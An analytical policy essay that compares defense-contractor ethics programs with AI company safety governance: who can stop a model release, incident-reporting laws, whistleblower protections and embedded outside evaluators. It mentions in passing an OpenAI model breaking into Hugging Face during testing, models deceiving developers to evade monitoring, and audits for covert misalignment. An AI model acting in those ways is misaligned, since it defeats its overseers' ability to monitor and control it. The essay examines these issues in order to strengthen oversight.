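If reports merely reflected how much misconduct a company had, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. They faced fewer, which is a quite persuasive reason not to punish a manager whose staff report a lot. But this is an association. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and companies with weaker corporate governance did use their reporting systems less. Advertising a hotline at a badly run company might therefore raise the number of calls and change little else.

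NAVEX (2025), a hotline vendor, found a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees in both 2023 and 2024. Using that as a rough benchmark, a company with 4,000 employees would receive about 63 reports a year, on everything from harassment to theft. An AI company of that size that received none would have reason to suspect that employees don't know about the reporting channel or don't trust it.

### Who can stop a release

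AI companies have built some of this structure around the decision to release a model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee, chaired by the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

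Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision together. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He had far more standing than a typical ethics director of 1996, but he had the same problem as the director who also administered contracts, because he helped lead the work he was supposed to restrain. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, response plans went to internal councils for approval.

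On paper, OpenAI's structure is closer to the Packard design, because outside directors can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's policy had the better reporting rule. Employees could report breaches anonymously to the officer, and complaints about the officer had a separate route to the board. Neither document describes an internal audit team that answers to outside directors, so the employees who run the safety process are also the main internal source of information about whether it works.

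OpenAI paused work on Astra, Anthropic paused general releases, and Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions a release that OpenAI delayed over safety concerns. These cases show that executives will accept some delay, but not that a safety team or a board committee could impose one on a chief executive who wanted to go ahead, which is the situation the structure is meant to handle.

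### The departures of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Coxon trained models and was not on a safety team. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that colleagues who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

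Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger was giving a personal view, but his freedom to do so while running the team is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates open criticism, at least from senior people. Сизов (2026) reports in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later presented a plan for more cautious development.

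David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on internal controls. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) summarizes an essay in which he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and relied on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards once problems appeared. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

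That reply doesn't address Robinson's complaint, which was about OpenAI's ordinary pace and culture, not whether it ever pauses. He thought pace and culture mattered more than any particular rule. His account alone isn't enough to establish whether he is right, and people who resign publicly are not a representative sample of the staff. But he knew the written process as well as almost anyone, and he still didn't think it made the company careful enough.

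Both resignations also show a limit of the hotline model. A defense contractor's hotline is for reporting rule violations, such as a false time card. Coxon and Robinson objected to decisions that their companies' own policies allowed, and an investigator who found no violation would close the file. AI companies therefore need a way to record dissent as well as violations. One option is to let any member of the safety staff attach a signed or anonymous objection to a release decision, and require the board committee to read it before the launch.

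Around the same time, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports. They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety group, according to Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info with an external AI*. A company that holds dangerous technology has to enforce secrecy. Still, the stricter it is about outside disclosure, the more its employees depend on the inside channel, and the more that channel has to work. (The law on reports to the government is a separate protection.)

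### Questions for an assessor

An assessor should ask for the most recent real case that supports each answer and talk to junior staff as well as executives. The assessor can also easily copy Soltes's method by sending a test concern through the reporting channel, with the board's permission, and checking who replies, how soon, and whether anyone investigates.

| Question | A bad answer |
|---|---|
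| Who can stop a release if the chief executive wants it to go ahead? | "We decide by consensus," or a board committee that hears about the model after the company has set the launch date |
| Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the head of safety? | The executive responsible for shipping the product |
| Who checks that staff ran the safety tests as described? | The team that ran them |
| Can the board committee hire its own technical experts? | Only with management's approval, or it never has |
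| How much time and staff does the responsible officer have? | The officer has another full-time job and borrows staff from the teams under review |
| How many concerns did staff raise last year, and what came of them? | None, which the company offers as proof that all is well |
| What happened to the last three people who objected to a release? | Nobody kept a record, or all three have left and nobody asked why |

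## Getting violations disclosed to the government

Hotlines and internal auditors alert a company's managers to violations, and the managers then have to decide whether to tell the government. In 1986, DII members promised to adopt procedures for disclosing violations to the government. For 22 years the Defense Department used incentives to encourage these disclosures, and then it made many of them mandatory. Contractors now disclose far more often than they did in the early 1990s, although the government still recovers little money from the disclosures. California requires AI companies to report some serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither state requires a company to report that it has broken its own safety rules.

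### The voluntary program

Consider again the contractor whose engineers charged their hours to the wrong contract. From July 1986, its managers could take the matter to the Defense Department's Voluntary Disclosure Program, which the department created to support the industry's new promises. GAO's *DOD Procurement* (1996), an evaluation by the General Accounting Office, describes how a case moved through the program:

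1. The company reported the matter to the department's inspector general, whose office decided whether to admit it. The company had to be a business entity, correct the problem promptly and completely, and cooperate fully with any investigation. It also could not be coming forward because it saw that the government was about to find out.
2. The company and the department signed a standard agreement, and the Justice Department had an opportunity to concur.
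3. The company generally carried out its own investigation.
4. Military criminal investigators verified the company's account, and another office considered suspension or debarment. The Justice Department alone decided whether to prosecute.

In return, the company could expect to pay less than treble damages (three times the government's loss). The government would wait until after the investigation to decide on suspension, coordinate the settlement among its agencies, and keep the information confidential as far as the law allowed. For a company that depended on Pentagon contracts, the delay in the suspension decision may have been worth more than the lower damages.

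Disclosing a violation did not give a company immunity. In one case, an official of the disclosing company destroyed records related to the disclosure. The official was sentenced to jail, and the company was criminally fined and debarred.

The ban on last-minute confessions was hard to apply because it depended on what a company knew and why it acted. The Pentagon admitted some companies to the program that the Justice Department thought had come forward only because discovery was imminent. Justice proposed a joint working group on the problem in 1992, but the two departments had not set one up when GAO reviewed the program. Some such rule is necessary, since otherwise a company could keep quiet until investigators were about to discover the violation and still receive the benefits. A deadline would be easier to judge than a motive, so a scheme could give credit only to companies that disclose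 within, for example, 30 days of finding the evidence.

### Eight years of voluntary disclosures

From the program's start to September 1994, 138 contractors made 325 disclosures. The yearly number peaked at 58 in fiscal 1988 and fell to 25 by fiscal 1994. More than 32,000 contractors were doing business with the department, but most were small, so the largest firms are a fairer test. Of the top 100 contractors, 48 made 222 of the disclosures, and the other 52 disclosed nothing in eight years. Some of the 52 may have had nothing to disclose, but it is unlikely that all of them did, given that the government was investigating 45 of the top 100 in 1985.

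One large contractor accounted for 23 of the 129 cases the department had closed. A count of disclosures can't show whether it was the worst offender in the industry or the most honest company.

Of the closed cases, 57 concerned costs charged to the wrong contract, 32 concerned substituted products, and only 14 concerned overpricing. Companies may have disclosed the frauds they could most easily find, since auditors who reported to the finance department were in a poor position to challenge its cost estimates.

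The Pentagon credited the program with recovering $290 million, about 17 percent of the $1.7 billion in settlements that the Justice Department reported for defense procurement fraud in fiscal 1987 to 1994. GAO considered this figure too high. The total included $75 million that a contractor had billed too early and that the Pentagon later paid in full, so the government's real loss was the interest. Without that amount, the total falls to about $215 million. It also included money from disclosures companies had made before the program existed. Of the 129 closed cases, 52 brought in nothing, and only 15 brought in $2 million or more.

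These low recoveries suggest that companies rarely reported their largest frauds. They are not a strong argument against the program, since a company that reports a $5,000 overcharge is doing what the government wants.

The program was also slow, which could discourage other companies from disclosing violations. Closed cases had taken an average of 2.8 years, including about seven months for the company's own investigation and nearly a year and a half for the government's audit or investigation. Another 173 cases were still open after an average of 3.5 years. The department's guidelines called for a progress report on every case every 90 days, followed by a meeting within two weeks. The program manager told GAO that investigators did not send the reports consistently and that the meetings weren't taking place, because of staff shortages and the priority given to new cases. Between October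 1994 and June 1995, the department closed two cases and accepted 15.

Companies caused some of the delay. A Justice Department official complained that few companies handed over all their witness interview notes, and that fewer still would give investigators a "road map" of the case. The Pentagon's program official replied that even a reluctant discloser cooperated far more than a company under an ordinary investigation, and both officials may well have been right.

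GAO could not fully evaluate the program because the two departments denied it access to open case files and withheld much of the material in closed ones. GAO also found errors in the Pentagon's data, whose open and closed cases add up to 302, not 325. The Justice Department nevertheless called the program remarkably effective at promoting honesty in business. Testing that claim would have required knowing how many violations companies had found but not disclosed.

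### Employees who sue for the government

If a company doesn't disclose a violation, an employee may. The False Claims Act lets a private person, called a relator, sue someone who has knowingly made a false claim for government money. Judge Willett (2026) describes the procedure in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The relator files the suit under seal and serves it only on the government, which has 60 days, or longer with the court's permission, to investigate. If the government joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, the relator can continue the suit alone.

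The government can also end the suit later, over the relator's objections. It did this to Brook Jackson, who had challenged the integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials after working for a company that ran trial sites. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026.

A successful suit brings treble damages plus civil penalties, and the relator receives a share. If a contractor overcharged the Pentagon by $1 million, the damages would be $3 million, and an illustrative 20 percent share would give the relator $600,000. Congress increased the relator's share in 1986, the year the Voluntary Disclosure Program began.

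These suits give a company a reason to disclose early. Because a suit begins under seal, managers who have found a fraud can't know whether an employee has already reported it, so delay is risky. But the suits can make managers reluctant to investigate. A Pentagon official told GAO that some contractors feared turning employees into potential relators, since more people learn of the suspected fraud during an internal investigation. One of them might sue before the company knew enough to make a proper disclosure. Other contractors said they would disclose anyway.

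The contractors had other reasons to stay silent, including a perceived duty to protect shareholders, uncertainty about prosecution, and the cost of an internal investigation, which they usually couldn't bill to the government.

After 1986, suits over defense contracts rose steadily while voluntary disclosures declined. The suits may have caused the decline, but GAO found no data to explain it. Only four of the 129 closed disclosure cases overlapped with a whistleblower suit. Perhaps companies that disclosed fraud left little for employees to sue over. Or companies may have disclosed some frauds while employees sued over others that the companies were hiding. The one overlapping case that GAO examined slightly favors the second explanation, because the suit guided the government's investigation, identified more fraud and increased the recovery. The count also leaves out open cases, and cases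 with a suit attached may take the longest to close, so four may understate the overlap.

Whistleblower suits now face a constitutional challenge. In a Medicare fraud case, a trial court held that relators, the whistleblowers who bring these suits, exercise government power without the appointment that the Constitution requires for federal officers. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on September 1, 2026, reasoning that a relator does not hold a continuing position because the role is personal and ends with the case, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). But it sent two other arguments back to the trial court, both about whether Congress can give private people power that belongs to the president.

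Every other federal appeals court that has considered such a challenge has rejected it. Still, three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question, and some Fifth Circuit judges want to revisit their own court's precedent. In March 2026, the Third Circuit heard similar arguments in an appeal against a $1.64 billion award, but that case has since gone to mediation. The suits remain available for now. Their defenders can also cite the Jackson ruling, because a relator looks less like an independent prosecutor if the government can end the case.

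### The duty to disclose since 2008

The mandatory disclosure rule made disclosure a contract requirement rather than an invitation. The current version is *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), a clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for government purchasing. A contractor must disclose when it has "credible evidence" that one of its managers, employees, agents or subcontractors has committed a federal crime involving fraud, conflict of interest, bribery or illegal gratuities, or has violated the False Claims Act. The violation must be connected to the award, performance or closeout of the contract. The contractor writes to the agency's inspector general and sends a copy to the official in charge of the contract.

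The clause requires "timely" disclosure but sets no specific number of days. The duty lasts until at least three years after the final payment. The 2008 rule applied the clause to contracts worth more than $5 million that ran for at least 120 days, and regulators have since raised the dollar threshold to account for inflation. An agency may suspend or debar a contractor that knowingly fails to disclose.

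The word "knowingly" is a weakness, because a company can avoid knowing about violations by not looking for them. So the clause also requires contractors to monitor for criminal conduct, run a hotline or similar channel, and periodically check whether their compliance program works. But small businesses and sellers of commercial products and services are exempt from those requirements. An AI company that sells the government a commercial service under this clause would have to disclose credible evidence of bribery, but would not have to set up the controls that might find it. The clause also would not require the company to disclose that a model was dangerous, unless the matter involved one of the listed violations.

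The clause partly addresses the old complaint that disclosures lacked road maps. It requires contractors to give the government enough information to identify the offense and the people responsible, and to give investigators access to employees with information. Contractors don't have to waive attorney-client privilege.

Regulators rewrote this part of the FAR in September 2025 during a wider effort to shorten the purchasing rules. The law firm Schwabe describes the changes as mostly minor, and contractors can still be suspended or debarred for nondisclosure. The clause was still in the edition that took effect on March 13, 2026.

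### Did the duty make a difference?

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) counts 410 contractor disclosures of fraud, conflicts of interest and bribery, apparently for a single year. The voluntary program averaged about 40 a year and received fewer than 410 in its first eight years combined.

The amount returned has not grown in the same way. Contractors returned more than $200 million in roughly the first decade of the duty, according to Capaccio's 2019 report *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste*. That is about $20 million a year, compared with about $26 million a year under the voluntary program after GAO's largest correction, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. The most likely explanation is that the duty has no minimum amount, so contractors that must report every credible case of time-card fraud report many small ones.

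Some disclosures do grow into larger cases. Sierra Nevada, an aerospace contractor, disclosed possible overpayments in December 2012 and later put them at up to $6 million. After two military agencies investigated and the Pentagon's contract auditors reviewed the matter, the company settled with the Justice Department for $14.7 million in February 2017. The process took more than four years, so making disclosure mandatory didn't fix the old program's slowness, at least in this case.

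A tenfold rise is large, and it fits the view that companies disclose more when silence can cost them their contracts. It isn't proof, for several reasons:

- The comparison jumps from 1994 to the 2020s. Disclosures may have been rising before 2008, and counts for the years on either side of the rule would be far more informative.
- The two regimes count different things. The old program turned away companies that expected to be caught, while the duty applies to them too.
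- Companies may have become better at finding violations, and the number and size of contracts also changed.
- There is no comparison group of similar contractors that escaped the duty.

The figures also can't show whether fraud has declined. False Claims Act recoveries in defense cases came to about $93 million in 2024, only 3.2 percent of the government's total under the Act, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Can Reverse the Decline in Defense FCA Cases*. The coalition, which promotes whistleblower suits, sees this as a sign that too few people are bringing cases, but a contractor might take it as evidence that compliance programs work.

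### What AI companies have to report

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier AI companies, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

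A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
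- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

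Most items on this list apply only after someone has been hurt. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone died or was injured as a result. A break-in like the one an OpenAI model carried out against Hugging Face during testing would be reportable only if it hurt someone, caused catastrophic damage, or involved the model deceiving its developer in the way the law describes. Defense contractors, by contrast, have to report credible evidence of fraud even if the government has not yet lost any money.

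SB 53 is stronger in other respects. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This turns a formerly voluntary promise into a legal duty, although the company still writes the promise and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

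New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers the same four kinds of incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its own finding. Large developers also pay for the office that enforces the law, so the office may avoid the staff shortage that slowed the Pentagon's program.

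The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, even if no one has been injured.

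| Regime | What a company must report | Deadline | Main penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Disclosure Program, 1986 | Nothing, but it could report suspected fraud | None | None |
| Mandatory disclosure rule, 2008 | Credible evidence of certain crimes and false claims | "Timely" | Suspension or debarment |
| SB 53, 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
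| RAISE Act, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state penalties in the table apply only to large developers, for which $1 million is a small sum. At the $500 million revenue threshold, it is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A defense contractor that hides a fraud, by contrast, risks losing access to its main customer.

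Congress could still replace the state laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes a conflict with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block models.

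By early December, the push to override state laws had weakened. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which would displace stronger state laws. Congress has passed none of them, so companies should plan to meet the state deadlines.

### Protection without a reward

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

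Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. The monthly updates should make it harder to ignore repeated calls like those ignored at ADT.

Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports at OpenAI, would probably have qualified, but Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, might not have. California's general whistleblower law does protect other employees who report violations. The special protection for covered employees does not extend to telling a journalist or an outside safety group.

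New York's RAISE Act offers less, since its final text dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Neither state pays whistleblowers or lets them sue on its behalf. In California, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover attorney's fees, but only the attorney general can seek the penalty for a safety violation. The False Claims Act model would be hard to copy because a skipped safety test may cause no loss for a court to triple and share with the whistleblower, as it can in a fraud case. Even 20 percent of California's maximum penalty would be $200,000, which may not compensate a senior AI researcher for a damaged career. A legislature that wanted to pay whistleblowers would probably need to set a fixed award. It could also pay for the information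 and leave the lawsuit to the government, which would avoid the constitutional dispute over whether private people can sue in the government's name.

### A skipped safety test

The largest gap concerns violations that have not yet caused harm. Suppose a large AI company's framework requires it to test, before releasing any new model, whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. After a launch, an engineer finds that the testing team reused an older model's results, but nobody has been hurt.

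Under SB 53 this is not a critical safety incident, so the company does not have to report it within 15 days. The company has broken its framework and may have published a false statement about the tests, so it could face penalties. But it has no duty to tell the attorney general, who will probably find out only if an employee speaks up. If a rule like the defense contractors' applied to safety frameworks, the engineer's evidence would be enough to require the company to disclose the violation in writing.

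A voluntary scheme could close this gap without waiting for legislation. Signatories could promise to notify a named agency in writing within 15 days of obtaining credible evidence that they failed to run a test or apply a safeguard that their framework requires. Disclosure could expose a company to a penalty, so the scheme would work better if the authorities agreed in advance to be more lenient with companies that disclose promptly. The agency would need a deadline for replying and enough technical staff to check each report.

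The agency should also publish the number of disclosures from each company every year. As with hotline reports, a high number isn't necessarily a bad sign. But if a signatory reported nothing year after year, as 52 of the top 100 defense contractors did, an outside assessor would know to examine how hard the signatory was looking for violations.

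## Having outsiders check the claims

A company's answers about its own conduct are more credible if an outsider has checked them. For the reports covering 1987 to 1991, outside accountants checked DII members' questionnaires every year, but only to confirm that the procedures existed and were in use. The industry then relaxed the requirement until members no longer needed any outside check. The evaluators who now work inside AI companies ask harder questions than the accountants did, but they have no common standard, and the companies set most of the terms of their work.

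### What the accountants attested to

Under the original wording of the DII's sixth principle, accountants would have filled in the questionnaire themselves. A task force of the Auditing Standards Board, part of the accountants' professional body, decided that the work should be an attestation, in which a company makes a claim and an outside accountant formally reports on it. The companies therefore had to answer first. The Defense Industry Initiative describes the resulting procedure in its 1996 report:

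1. The company completed the questionnaire and wrote a letter asserting that its answers reflected policies and programs in operation during the reporting period.
2. It submitted both to its own public accountants, or to a similar independent organization, and chose either an examination or a less extensive review.
3. The checkers visited plants, interviewed managers and read documents such as hotline logs, training attendance sheets and board minutes. In an examination they also spoke to randomly selected employees. The company's internal auditors often helped.
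4. Examiners gave an opinion that the company had presented its answers appropriately. Reviewers said only that they had noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.
5. The company sent its answers and the opinion to a central body, which checked that the paperwork was consistent and published results for the signatories as a group.

Question 16 asked whether the company continuously monitored adherence to its code and to procurement law. Suppose the contractor whose engineers charged their hours to the wrong contract answered yes. A reviewer would ask officials how the monitoring worked, or read a description of it, and might learn that internal auditors sampled time cards every quarter. An examiner would do the same but also look for more evidence, such as the auditors' reports, and could confirm that the auditors had sampled the cards.

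If the auditors had checked only that a supervisor had signed each card, they would have caught nothing, because the manager who ordered the false charges would have signed every card. The company could still have received a clean opinion at either level, because the opinions did not cover whether a program was effective or whether the company obeyed procurement law. One question, which the DII later dropped, required the accountants to comment on effectiveness, but their comments went to the board, not the public.

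*In Defense of Ethics* (Fiorelli, 1991) summarized the arrangement as an independent outside audit with public results. That was accurate, but the public results were only group totals, and a reader could easily have expected more. Outsiders could not tell from the totals which company had answered no or which had chosen the lighter check. Anonymity may make a company more willing to admit a gap, but by 1996 the DII was reporting that all its signatories had the required programs, so there were few admissions left to protect. Anonymity also kept companies from getting public credit for choosing the stricter examination.

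### How the outside check disappeared

In 1992 the DII's steering committee decided that a company needed an outside audit only once every three years. In the other years a company officer could certify the questionnaire answers, provided that an outsider had previously checked a questionnaire on which every answer was yes. From 1995 an officer's certificate, backed by internal audits and some supporting documents, was enough every year.

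The committee's reason for the first change was that most signatories had already had five years of outside checks. That is a fair reason to check less often, since accountants cost money and little is learned from confirming a sixth time that a company has a hotline, but it doesn't justify stopping. A program that ran well in 1991 can deteriorate by 1997, and the prospect of an outside visit might help keep it going.

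The industry replaced the outside accountants with internal auditors rather than having the accountants examine the harder question of whether the programs worked. When Peat Marwick surveyed the internal auditors in 1986, many reported to the finance chief. The steering committee, made up of senior executives from the signatory companies, could relax the check on their own companies without anyone else's consent, and it did.

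An academic critique published in 1993, before the outside check had gone completely, already concluded that the DII fell short as self-regulation. It gave four reasons:

- The DII did not secure the cooperation of the whole industry.
- It set no uniform standards of conduct.
- It did not hold signatories accountable for creating a strong system.
- It left in place the organizational and market pressures to behave unethically.

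The last is a lot to ask of any voluntary scheme. Because of the second and third, a weak program could pass even a perfect examination.

The current principles of the Defense Industry Initiative still promise regular public reports, but they no longer mention a questionnaire or an outside attestation.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested an AI model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside the companies. But it is hard to disagree with its point about timing, because the model in that incident was unreleased.

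In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. The agreements that followed differ a good deal:

| Assessor and company | Main subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
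| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's assessments of the risks from its models | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports, subject to redaction |
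| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected internal tests | One report, subject to redaction, with nothing on models used only internally |
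| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training by studying models' inner workings | Researchers embedded with OpenAI | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies METR's team with equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR at least has other funding, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but they have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

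OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out its four agreements in November. The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, an easy and useful safeguard that the DII never had. Transluce can also take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its findings without redactions.

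The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was behaving like the one that attacked Hugging Face, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Having the company vouch for what its staff told an outsider is an odd reversal of the DII's procedure, in which the outsider vouched for the company's claim. Apollo may at least say when OpenAI has declined to attest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

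Goodfire's work looks least like a check. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, which seems right because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may still make the models safer.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that all this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to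 deepen the arrangements. Standards are indeed lacking, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had a month earlier.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives evaluators an unusually structured argument to check. Its section on misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, makes eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.

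On October 20 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

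A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. Anthropic is working to improve its models, and reassurance based on their limited capabilities stops being valid as they improve.

METR's review judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, which no DII accountant had to do in public. But the review had a thinner factual basis in one way, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas DII accountants visited plants and interviewed managers. The METR reviewers also worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

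METR had far more access for its next assessment, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers move faster. By contrast, the review that Anthropic could have vetoed appeared uncut. This difference isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, because an evaluator with deeper access sees more confidential material that it can't publish.

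METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish that doubt about a named company, which the DII's group reports never allowed.

When readers can't see the evidence, they have to trust the evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they shouldn't trust METR, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can later forbid anything it does. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have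 a conflict of interest.

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's criticisms since then are evidence against the idea that METR's staff are too friendly to object. A DII contractor's own accountants also had a conflict of interest, since they risked losing a client. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, while a bank has no such power over its examiners.

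### Five choices in designing a check

| Choice | DII, reports for 1987–1991 | AI companies, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | Each company, which could use its own accountants | Each company; OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff |
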